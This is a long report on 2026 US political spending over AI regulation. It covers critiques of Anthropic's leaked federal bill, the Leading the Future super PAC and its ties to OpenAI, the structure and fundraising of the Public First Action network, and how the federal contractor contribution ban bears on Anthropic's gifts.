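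### What the critics said and how Anthropic replied

Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. This is a serious risk because the company being audited would choose and pay the auditor. The ban on payments tied to results would not remove it, since an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even when the fee is fixed. Earlier, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock had called Obernolte and Trahan's June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws.

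Other critics focused on the court's role. The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This omission may matter less than it seems, because Commerce would already have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. The imminence requirement is the bigger obstacle, because a model might give many people the means to build a biological weapon months before anyone tried, and Commerce would struggle to show in court that an attack was about to happen.

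Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken the thresholds for deaths and damage from California law. That is accurate, but California uses them to define the risks that companies must plan for and disclose, while the bill used them to decide when a court could stop a model. A high threshold does much less harm in California's law, because at worst a company leaves a smaller risk out of a document.

Cimino said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, and compared it to emergency orders on workplace safety and chemicals. Anthropic had recently faced such power when the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to force it to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Mowshowitz took the risk of abuse seriously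 but rejected the comparison, because workplace accidents are limited in scale and losing control of an AI system might be permanent. Mowshowitz would let the government suspend a model first and argue in court afterwards. The framework's temporary orders would have allowed roughly that, with a deadline to protect the company.

Calvin also argued that the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model than it is under existing law. This is clearly true of state courts, which could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. The effect on the federal government is less certain. Stanciuc reported that the bill barred any agency or official other than Commerce from suspending a model, while Cimino said it did not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. Both accounts can be true only if the ban has an exception for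 those powers.

Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent AI audits, objected that the bill would freeze the rules, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. That fault is particularly awkward in a bill from Anthropic, whose chief executive had argued in June that legislation moves far too slowly to keep up with AI.

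Cimino conceded most on preemption, saying the wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it to match the framework. The new version would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Cimino also gave a political reason for including preemption at all, saying some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not limit regulation. That reason weakened about two weeks later, when Democrats won both chambers.

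### After the leak

No revised bill had become public by early December. The newest statement of what Anthropic wants is Amodei's late-November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and measures to slow the most advanced development. Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with some voluntarily.

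These proposals go well beyond both the February aims and the leaked bill. Cimino said in October that Anthropic was still working out whether some of Amodei's recent ideas could become legislation, which may explain why the bill left them out. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary on the essay, uses the phrase "a federal floor, not a ceiling", meaning that states could enforce stricter laws. However, the essay is only an outline, while the October dispute was over the wording of particular clauses. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported "a chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals.

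## Identifying the other side: Leading the Future and its ties to OpenAI

Leading the Future, the biggest super PAC network in AI politics, held most of the "vast resources" that Anthropic complained about in February 2026. News reports often call the network "OpenAI-linked". OpenAI's president and his wife supplied about a third of its super PAC's money, and another OpenAI executive advised on setting it up. No public record shows that OpenAI itself funded the network.

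### Origins and aims

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025) named several early backers: the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI search company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president and co-founder Greg Brockman with his wife, Anna. Andreessen Horowitz is also an investor in OpenAI.

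Two strategists run the network. Zac Moffatt, a Republican, was digital director of Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign, and Josh Vlasto, a Democrat, used to work for Senator Chuck Schumer. They planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The first three are the states that now have frontier AI laws.

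The network has a super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and a 501(c)(4) called Build American AI. In 2025 the network ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that the network has also opposed candidates who want stricter AI regulation or a halt to new data centres.

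In its launch announcement, Leading the Future promised to support "policies that unlock the transformative and economic benefits of AI". It makes the industry's usual case for a national rule, citing fifty state regimes and competition with China. It also argues for working with both parties, and its spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, has spoken of building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". The bipartisan approach is practical, because the Senate filibuster would make it hard for a group with allies in only one party to get preemption of state laws passed.

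The bipartisan approach angered the White House, which did not want AI money helping Democrats. Tech Oversight's *The AI Midterms, The OpenAI Serial Liar Problem*, a newsletter from a group hostile to the network, quotes senior aides who called the approach "a slap in the face". Their complaint is some evidence that the network did intend to work with Democrats, as it had said.

### The model it took from Fairshake

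Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, which Vlasto had also advised. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the strategy as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who want regulation the industry dislikes, and giving generously to allies or possible allies in both parties. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the Ohio senator who chaired the banking committee, and both lost.

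Much of the benefit comes from influencing politicians in races the group never enters. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, said such spending was partly "about sending a signal to other politicians" (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). A state legislator who sees a colleague lose after sponsoring an AI bill may quietly drop a similar one without the super PAC spending anything. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, was an obvious person to make an example of. The industry had spent more than $2.4 million against him by early April (Shaw 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor*).

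The method may work less well for AI than it did for cryptocurrency. Fairshake had no rival of comparable size, so politicians it threatened could expect little help. The Public First network might help those threatened by Leading the Future, which makes the threat weaker.

AI is also unpopular. In an NBC News poll from March 2026, 57% of voters thought its risks outweighed its benefits. That does not necessarily defeat the strategy, because people who dislike AI may still vote based on other issues. Rogelberg cites research by the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose that ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had risen in importance faster than any other issue.

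Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) also concludes that AI donors are following the cryptocurrency industry's example. It counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and "dark money" groups before the midterms. That total includes Anthropic's money, so it does not show how much Leading the Future's side raised. The center describes the giving as "an open effort to elect candidates", but Anthropic had barred its gift from being used in elections.

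### Who paid, and how much

Leading the Future announced more than $100 million in backing at its launch and had increased that figure to $125 million by February 2026. Its FEC reports showed much less. The super PAC took in $50.8 million in 2025, and the network had $49.6 million in cash at the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The super PAC's receipts had reached $75.8 million by June 30, 2026, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026).

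Almost all of it came from four people. The last row but one in this table is the total minus their gifts.

| Donor | By the end of 2025 | By June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | $12.5 million | $25 million |
| Ben Horowitz | $12.5 million | $25 million |
| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Everyone else | About $0.8 million | About $0.8 million |
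| Total | $50.8 million | $75.8 million |

Andreessen and Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had given twice as much as the Brockmans. Perplexity was a prominent backer at the launch, and Tech Oversight also names executives at Palantir, a data and defence company, as backers. Any money the super PAC had received from either source by June must have been under $1 million.

About $49 million of the claimed $125 million had not appeared in the super PAC's reports by June 30. About half of that gap is probably a second gift of $25 million that the Brockmans had promised but not made. The rest may have been other unpaid promises, or money given to Build American AI, whose donors are secret. Neither explanation would make the claim a lie, but "raised" overstated the total if it included promises.

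The same caution applies to the total of more than $200 million that CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) gives for the two largest AI networks, because that figure came from the groups themselves. CNBC's own analysis of FEC data found that they had spent at least $44 million on 40 congressional candidates by the end of June.

Leading the Future still had far more to spend than its opponents. In the second quarter of 2026 it gave $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission and kept $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The three super PACs in the Public First network had about $2.1 million combined at that point, not counting any money their parent nonprofit held. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future had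 just over $20 million left after the election.

Some of the spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sledge, who found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. Critics of the Public First network's undisclosed donors have a fair point, but Leading the Future isn't very transparent either.

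### What "OpenAI-linked" means

On June 1, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. It said the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future "in a personal capacity", and denied directing the network or having "visibility into their operations".

The FEC reports support the claim about super PACs, since the Brockmans' gifts appear under their own names. But Brockman's gift differs from an ordinary employee's because he is OpenAI's president, has a large financial interest in it, and gave to a group that wanted lighter regulation of the company's products. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI rules.

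The company's statement also left out the role of Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. Lehane advised on creating the super PACs and Build American AI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. People in AI policy circles believe he also picked Vlasto to help lead the network, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. OpenAI confirmed that Lehane "was consulted" while others were setting up the super PAC, but said he was no longer involved.

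In *The Shell Game*, Maio emphasizes Lehane's seat on the board of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange and founding funder of Fairshake. The seat suggests that Lehane knew the Fairshake model well, but it does not show whether OpenAI funded a group based on that model.

The best evidence for a closer connection comes from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI. On May 3 he texted Transformer that "four separate entities" funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto.

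Leading the Future and OpenAI both flatly denied that OpenAI had funded Build American AI, and OpenAI said the Brockmans had not given to the nonprofit either. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. Leamer also said that Leading the Future funds Build American AI, so Brockman's gifts to the super PAC could have reached the nonprofit indirectly. This reading would reconcile Leamer's first message with the denials, but it fits less well with the phrase "corporate funders". It would also still mean that the head of the network's nonprofit thought OpenAI had influence. Build American AI's unpublished donor records would probably settle the question.

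Policy changes are weaker evidence. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed SB 315 instead. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 soon afterwards, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against one of the act's authors. Transformer noted that these moves closely followed OpenAI's. But the Illinois legislature had already passed SB 315, and the RAISE Act was already law, so the network gave up little by endorsing them and may simply have thought it was good politics.

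They also put the network at odds with some of its biggest donors' other projects. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also backs, opposed both laws. If OpenAI controlled Leading the Future, it would have had to overrule donors who had given twice as much as OpenAI's president.

### The staff revolt and the missing $25 million

Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told The New York Times that the second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter. Some accounts therefore report a $50 million commitment and others a $25 million gift. FEC reports show that the couple had paid $25 million by June 30. The super PAC's receipts grew by almost exactly $25 million in the first half of 2026, and the new gifts from Andreessen and Horowitz account for that growth.

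By then OpenAI's staff had been objecting for weeks. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reconstructs the dispute from internal Slack messages. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC. On June 1 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed staff a preview of the company's public statement. Some welcomed it, and Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said employees could now show it to congressional staff.

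About ten days later, Brockman told employees on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become. He wrote that he and Anna had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times first reported this on September 30.

By mid-July, seven OpenAI employees had given a total of more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter safety rules and was founded partly to counter Leading the Future. According to Axios, OpenAI staff were also among the employees of three AI companies who together gave more than $2 million to the Public First super PAC. These sums are much smaller than the Brockmans' gifts, but they show that some OpenAI employees wanted rules that the company's president was helping to fund opposition to.

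Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's decision. Brockman's message mentions the effect on staff, which supports the claim of pressure from inside. He may also have had other reasons, since he said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of Leading the Future's spending decisions.

In October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that the AI industry's political spending was clearly not working. According to ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of the article, Altman was explaining why the public had turned against AI. He said that putting money into politics would not improve people's opinion of AI, and that the industry needed to deal with the problems they were worried about. He was talking about AI's reputation more than about whether advertisements win elections. His judgement was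 also convenient, since he used the interview to distance OpenAI from Leading the Future and the investors behind it.

### A rivalry, and only partly a proxy war

Anthropic's first donation followed a public dispute with OpenAI over advertising. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. In early February, Anthropic released Super Bowl commercials that mocked chatbots for slipping ads into personal advice and promised that Claude would carry none. Altman publicly called the commercials dishonest and accused Anthropic of selling an expensive product to rich people. Anthropic announced its donation about a week later.

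The quarrel was about how to make money from chatbots. It made it easy to see the donation as part of a feud, but the companies' differences over regulation were real and separate from it. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman still described those differences as significant in October. He argued that people should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and the freedom to use it. He also objected to the idea that one laboratory should hold dangerous AI and share out the gains. Anthropic replied that its proposed rules applied only to frontier models.

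Even so, the two companies had moved closer on policy by then. OpenAI had endorsed SB 315 and suggested that the three frontier laws could set the standard for a federal one. In September Altman supported Amodei's call to slow AI development and said OpenAI would give outside testers the same access as its staff.

Rogelberg's article calls the Bores race a "proxy war" between Anthropic and OpenAI. The phrase is partly accurate, since senior people at each company gave at least $1 million to opposing networks, which disagreed about regulation and spent heavily on opposite sides of the primary. Kovacevich argues that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's lobbying for state AI laws. "Absent Anthropic trying to advance those laws", he told Rogelberg, the conflict might not have happened.

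He probably overstates Anthropic's role. Legislators such as Bores and California's Scott Wiener wrote the bills, and Anthropic gave only tentative support to Wiener's first one, SB 1047, in 2024. The industry also had a more immediate reason to organise in August 2025, since the Senate had just rejected the moratorium.

The phrase also treats each network as an arm of one company. Two-thirds of Leading the Future's money came from Andreessen and Horowitz, who have investments across the AI industry and have long objected to state regulation for their own reasons. They would have had good reason to fund it even if Anthropic and OpenAI got along well. On the other side, Rogelberg lists Public First Action among the super PACs that supported Bores, although it is a nonprofit and could not spend Anthropic's money on elections.

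If anything, the two companies behaved even more differently than the comparison suggests. Anthropic gave $40 million of its own money to a political advocacy group and set up an employee-funded PAC. OpenAI said it had done neither as of June 2026, and it left the giving to its president.

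## Choosing a channel: how Public First Action is built and why a company would give to it

Public First Action was less than three months old when Anthropic announced its first gift, and it had not yet won an election or helped pass a law. But two former members of Congress from opposite parties led it, and its legal structure allowed it to accept corporate donations of any size.

### Founders and agenda

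Brad Carson and Chris Stewart announced the project in late November 2025. Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*, quoting The Hill, reports that they planned a nonprofit and a super PAC for each party and wanted to raise $50 million for candidates who supported AI safeguards. Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* cites a November 25 New York Times report that senior Anthropic employees were discussing how the company could spend on politics, and that its executives would probably donate to Carson's network. When the Examiner asked, neither Carson nor a spokesperson would promise to refuse Anthropic's money.

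Carson, the Democrat, represented eastern Oklahoma in the House from 2001 to 2005, held senior posts in the Army and the Defense Department under President Obama, and led the University of Tulsa until May 2025. He is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that argues for federal AI rules. Stewart, the Republican, represented Utah for more than a decade. About six weeks before the launch, he became chair of the AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump (*AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team*, 2025). He said then that the team's approach "takes inspiration from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan". That background probably makes Republicans who would distrust a safety group funded from San Francisco more willing to listen to him.

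On its website, the group gives its purpose as "mitigating major AI risks", Reuters reported, and lists accountability and transparency first among its issues. In February it began sending a questionnaire to candidates for Congress, governor and attorney general. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) lists the subjects as transparency, children, jobs, national security, whistleblowers, and how to divide AI policy between Washington and the states. Much of this matches what Anthropic asked for in February. Child safety and jobs were not among the company's four aims, but voters care more about them than about safety frameworks.

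The group's February advertisement for Senator Blackburn also praised her TRUMP America AI Act, which would turn the president's call for a national framework into law. The group opposes preemption, but only conditionally. In July Carson told CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order". Anthropic's condition was much the same, so the group's position is compatible with a bill like the one Anthropic later drafted.

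### Fundraising

By late February the group had raised nearly $50 million and increased its goal to $75 million, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). In mid-April Carson said it had more than $50 million in cash, and by June 30 the group said it had raised more than $80 million in total. All these figures come from the group. Anyone can check a super PAC's claims against its FEC reports, as reporters did with Leading the Future. But a nonprofit's total income becomes public only in a tax return filed after the year ends, and the public version omits donors' names.

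By the group's figures, Anthropic had given about 40% of the money by late February and no more than a quarter by the end of June. The second gift probably brought its share back to around 40%. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a profile of the network based largely on FEC records, calls Anthropic its chief funder. Anthropic is the largest publicly known donor, but if the group's totals are right, most of the money came from others.

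### One nonprofit and three super PACs

Donors can give to Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name them, or directly to one of the super PACs, which must disclose their donors. Public First Action can also pass any amount on to the super PACs.

Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. The third super PAC, Public First, can support either party. According to Citation Needed, it registered on December 12, 2025, a little over two weeks after Defending Our Values. Early reports had used the name Public First for the nonprofit, which may help explain why several news outlets thought a super PAC had received Anthropic's gift.

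The super PACs can also give money to each other. Axios reported that Public First sent $740,000 to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values in the first quarter of 2026. Public First therefore works partly as a distributor of money to the other two.

No part of the network may give money to a federal candidate, so it buys advertisements. The nonprofit can buy them itself, and the FEC's *PUBLIC FIRST ACTION INC* lists it as a filer of "electioneering communications", the legal term for the broadcast advertisements that Congress began to regulate in 2002.

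The ban on coordination bars the super PACs from spending at a candidate's request or suggestion, using a campaign's private information to plan advertisements, or republishing its materials, according to Political Law Briefing (2026). Asking candidates for their policy views, as the questionnaire does, is allowed. In October 2026 the FEC could not penalise anyone for breaking these rules, because penalties need four votes and four of its six seats were vacant, as Shultz (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*.

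### Six ways to spend money on AI policy

The table compares the main routes open to a company. "Election" here means a single round of voting, so a primary and a general election count separately.

| Route | Limit | What the public learns | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | None | Quarterly spending and subjects, but not which officials the lobbyists met | Starts at once; results may take years |
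| Trade association | None on membership fees | The association's lobbying total, but rarely each member's share | Depends on members agreeing |
| Employee-funded PAC | $5,000 a year from each person; $5,000 to a candidate per election, or $3,500 while the PAC is new | Donors of more than $200, and every candidate who receives money | Months to build up a fund |
| Executives' personal gifts | $3,500 to a candidate per election; none to a super PAC | Name, employer and amount | Immediate |
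| Gift to a 501(c)(4) | None | Usually nothing, unless the donor or the group announces it | Immediate |
| Gift to a super PAC | None | Donor and amount, sometimes only after the vote | Immediate |

Lobbying lets a company talk directly to the people who write the rules. Technology companies with major AI operations spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to the newsletter *The Influence Machine*. A lobbyist can supply facts and draft wording, but cannot protect a legislator who fears a hostile advertising campaign in the next primary. Access also depends on good relations, and from March 2026 Anthropic was suing the Pentagon for designating it a supply-chain risk. Drafts can also leak, as Anthropic's did in October.

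That month the company was also preparing a "presidential engagement" programme to advise candidates before the 2028 election. The programme aimed to explain AI and "the case for governing it well" to serious candidates in both parties (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates on AI*). Such advice can be influential without any donation, particularly when few candidates have their own experts.

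A trade association spreads the cost among its members and makes each one less conspicuous. It would have suited Anthropic badly, because an association has to take positions its members can share, and much of the industry wanted the preemption that Anthropic opposed. A company also can't use an association to give corporate money to candidates. The FEC's *Corporate PAC Operations, Part 1* (2025) explains that the ban on corporate contributions covers incorporated trade associations, although they may set up PACs as companies do.

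Anthropic's own PAC, AnthroPAC, has a bipartisan board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties*. *Forming a Corporate Political Action Committee*, a guide by the law firm Venable, explains that a company may pay its PAC's running costs but can normally seek donations only from a "restricted class" that includes salaried employees with decision-making authority.

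AnthroPAC had raised $403,937 by October 14, about 2% of the first gift to Public First Action. It would have needed the maximum contribution from 4,000 people to collect $20 million in a year. Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026) lists donations totaling $104,000 to 43 Republicans and $94,250 to 38 Democrats, plus $15,000 to each of the four committees that run the parties' congressional campaigns. Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI, each received $3,500.

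Sums like these hardly affect who wins, and are more useful for maintaining good relations with people already in office. A company PAC can also embarrass its sponsor, because its recipients are public and almost any list covering both parties will include someone staff or customers dislike.

Executives who give to a super PAC can give much more than a PAC can, as Dario Amodei did with $1 million in 2026. The company is not allowed to reimburse them, and outsiders may still treat the gift as company strategy. The Brockmans' donations caused OpenAI that problem on a large scale, and Anthropic has had a smaller version of it. Shultz found that Michelle Valentine, who is married to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, began making maximum donations to Republicans in April 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration. Brown's few earlier donations had gone to candidates on the Democratic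 side, and Shultz called the change a "conveniently timed rebrand". The timing is suggestive, but people can change their politics, and the filings do not show why she gave.

Meta has used super PACs openly. It put $45 million into one that opposes state AI bills, and Axios reported in February that Meta was putting $65 million into two more, one for each party. A company can also start its own quickly, since a new committee need only register within ten days of receiving or spending money, according to Political Law Briefing's *Setting Up and Operating a Federal Super PAC*. The company's name then appears in the filings, and opponents can blame the company for every attack advertisement. Anthropic faced a more basic obstacle, because super PACs may not accept money from federal contractors.

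### What the nonprofit offered Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic had fewer practical choices than the table lists. AnthroPAC did not exist, and even if it had, it could not have raised a comparable sum. A trade association would probably have taken the side opposed to Anthropic's, and a gift to a super PAC was legally dangerous. Anthropic could have bought issue advertisements in its own name, but viewers might well distrust an AI company's advice on how to regulate AI companies. A gift to Public First Action would pay for a large public campaign under another organization's name.

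Donors usually choose a 501(c)(4) for secrecy, which Anthropic gave up by announcing its gift. Anthropic also restricted the money so that it could not fund election work in federal, state, or local races, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* reported. The group could still use the money to run polls, lobby, and pay for issue advertisements that praised politicians by name.

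Donors could also hope to change how politicians saw the risk of supporting AI rules. Soon after the launch, the blogger danieleth argued in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that a serious opponent to Leading the Future would matter even with half as much money. Politicians already expected AI companies to spend heavily, but they did not expect anyone to spend heavily on the other side. The first advertisements in a race also tend to have more effect than later ones, because they make an unknown candidate's name familiar. This is a good argument for funding the network's super PACs, but a weaker one for giving money that could not go to them, although few politicians knew of the restriction at first.

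The choice also had drawbacks. Anthropic could restrict its own gift, but other people decided which politicians to praise. Giving to a group that does not disclose its donors also exposed Anthropic to a charge of hypocrisy. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million from donors it would not name to its super PACs, while making transparency its leading issue. The criticism applies more to the group and those donors than to Anthropic, which disclosed that it was a donor. But Anthropic had been slow to tell the public what its money could pay for. PYMNTS cites a Wall Street Journal report that the second gift could renew the company's feud with the White House.

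### Why each party has its own arm

The reasons for using a separate super PAC for each party are political. No law requires it, and Public First can legally support both parties. A Republican candidate in a primary may not want help from a committee that also backs Democrats, and some donors want their money to go to only one party. Leading the Future and Meta also divide their super PACs by party.

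Separate arms also make it easier to give each audience its own message. Stewart said that protecting children and workers and keeping advanced technology from China "are not partisan issues", but the network presents them differently to each party. In July it began a $15 million Republican project with more than $7 million of advertising featuring four Republicans in Congress, Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton, Ashley Moody and Byron Donalds, the Washington Examiner reported. Like Leading the Future, the network also has reason to want allies in both parties because of the Senate filibuster.

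Some people who want AI rules dislike the results. A commenter on Transformer's article accused the group of funding "MAGA conservatives" with no real commitment to AI safety against more moderate Republicans, and of alienating possible allies on the left by entering divisive Democratic primaries. This is a serious risk for a single-issue group, because supporting anyone who says the right things about AI may help elect people who do little about it and annoy people who would have done more.

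The design also makes the network harder for voters to recognise. Someone who sees an advertisement from Defending Our Values cannot tell from the name that the group is concerned with AI or that it has a sister committee supporting Democrats. Campaign Legal Center objects more broadly to AI money going to candidates "regardless of political affiliation", because it thinks such spending drowns out ordinary voters. That objection applies to the Public First network as well as its opponents, even though the network's general position on regulation is popular.

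Helping Republicans in close general elections could even have worked against the network's main aim, since a blanket ban on state AI laws became much less likely once Democrats won Congress. The network largely avoided this problem by focusing on primaries. According to Citation Needed, it spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and about $7.3 million on Republican contests, but $13.2 million of the Democratic money went to supporting Alex Bores. Outside his race, the network spent about three times as much on the Republican side.

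## Checking what a federal contractor's money may pay for

Companies that do business with the US government may not give money to influence federal elections. Anthropic was almost certainly such a company when it made each of its gifts, so letting Public First Action spend the money on congressional races could have put both in legal trouble. The restriction on Anthropic's money avoided that problem, but it did less to limit the group's election spending, because the group could still use other donors' money for campaigns.

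### The contractor ban

The ban is in section 30119 of title 52 of the U.S. Code, *Contributions by Government contractors* (2014). It applies to anyone with a contract to supply goods or personal services to a federal agency, or to sell it land or buildings, if Congress appropriates any of the money that pays for the contract. A contractor may not "directly or indirectly" contribute to a party, a committee or a candidate, or to anyone else "for any political purpose or use". It is also illegal to promise a contribution or to knowingly ask a contractor for one, so Public First Action had its own reason to be careful.

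The ban begins when contract negotiations start and lasts until the contractor finishes the work or the negotiations end, whichever is later. The FEC's regulations, set out in eCFR's *Federal Contractors*, treat any change to a contract as a contract. They exempt state and local elections and let a contractor's employees, officers and shareholders give their own money. A contractor may also run a PAC that its employees fund. The ban therefore did not stop AnthroPAC or Dario Amodei's personal gift of $1 million.

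The FEC describes the ban as covering contributions "in connection with federal elections", though the phrase "any political purpose" sounds broad enough to cover lobbying too. Campaign finance law generally defines a contribution as something given "for the purpose of influencing" a federal election. On that reading, a contractor may pay a nonprofit to lobby Congress or teach the public about AI.

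Three people with federal contracts challenged the ban in *Wagner v. FEC*, arguing that it violated their right to free speech. In July 2015 all 11 judges of a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it. They reasoned that companies and individuals might trade donations for contracts, or appear to, and that officials should award contracts on merit. The judges also noted that the ban is temporary and leaves contractors other ways to take part in politics.

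The court considered only an individual contractor's gifts to candidates and parties, because two of the three contractors had finished their contracts by the time it ruled. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out in *DC Circuit Upholds 44-Year-Old Ban* (2015) that the court had not addressed gifts by companies or contractors' gifts to super PACs. A company could argue that the courts' reasons for allowing unlimited gifts to super PACs also apply to contractors. National Law Review's *Circuit Court Upholds Federal Contractor Contribution Ban* advised contractors to consult a lawyer before relying on that argument. The FEC later fined a contractor for giving to a super PAC.

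### Whether Anthropic was a contractor

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year "other transaction agreement" to develop prototypes, with a ceiling of $200 million. Such agreements are legally binding but free the military from some of the rules on ordinary contracts, as Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* (2025) explains. The ceiling is a poor guide to how much Anthropic received. HigherGov, a procurement database, lists the agreement as worth up to $1,999,998, but also includes the department's announcement of $200 million.

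A lawyer might argue that this kind of agreement is not a "contract" under the ban. That argument looks risky because the law covers "any contract" for the listed goods and services, and the Pentagon office that made the awards announced them as "contract awards" (CDAO, 2025).

Anthropic's second agreement, made in August 2025, was with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies. It was much closer to an ordinary sale than the first agreement. Under a programme called OneGov, executive agencies could buy Claude through the Multiple Award Schedule, the administration's main purchasing catalogue, according to GSA (2025).

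The 2026 dispute with the Pentagon did not clearly end Anthropic's status as a contractor. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On February 27, fifteen days after the first gift, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology. The same day, the General Services Administration ended the OneGov deal and took Anthropic off its purchasing schedule, as Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported. Agencies had six months to phase out Anthropic's products, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026).

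A federal judge in San Francisco paused Trump's order on March 26, and the GSA restored Anthropic to its earlier position on April 3 (GSA, 2026). The same judge ruled for the company again in August. On September 25, a US appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's separate decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

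FedScoop (2026) reported that federal employees were still using Claude under a OneGov deal in the summer of 2026, around the time of the second gift. The ban applies while a company is performing or negotiating a federal contract, even if it is in a dispute with the government. Anthropic therefore had good reason to assume that the ban applied at the time of both gifts.

### The warning about nonprofits

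Soon after Public First Action launched, and before Anthropic had given anything, the Washington Examiner described how a contractor could get around the ban by giving secretly to the nonprofit, which could then pass the money to a super PAC.

Craig Holman, a lobbyist for the watchdog group Public Citizen, told the Examiner that this would still be illegal if the contractor earmarked the money by telling the nonprofit to pass it to the super PAC. He said the FEC tended to "look the other way" when contractors gave indirectly. He had filed many complaints about such gifts, and none had led to enforcement.

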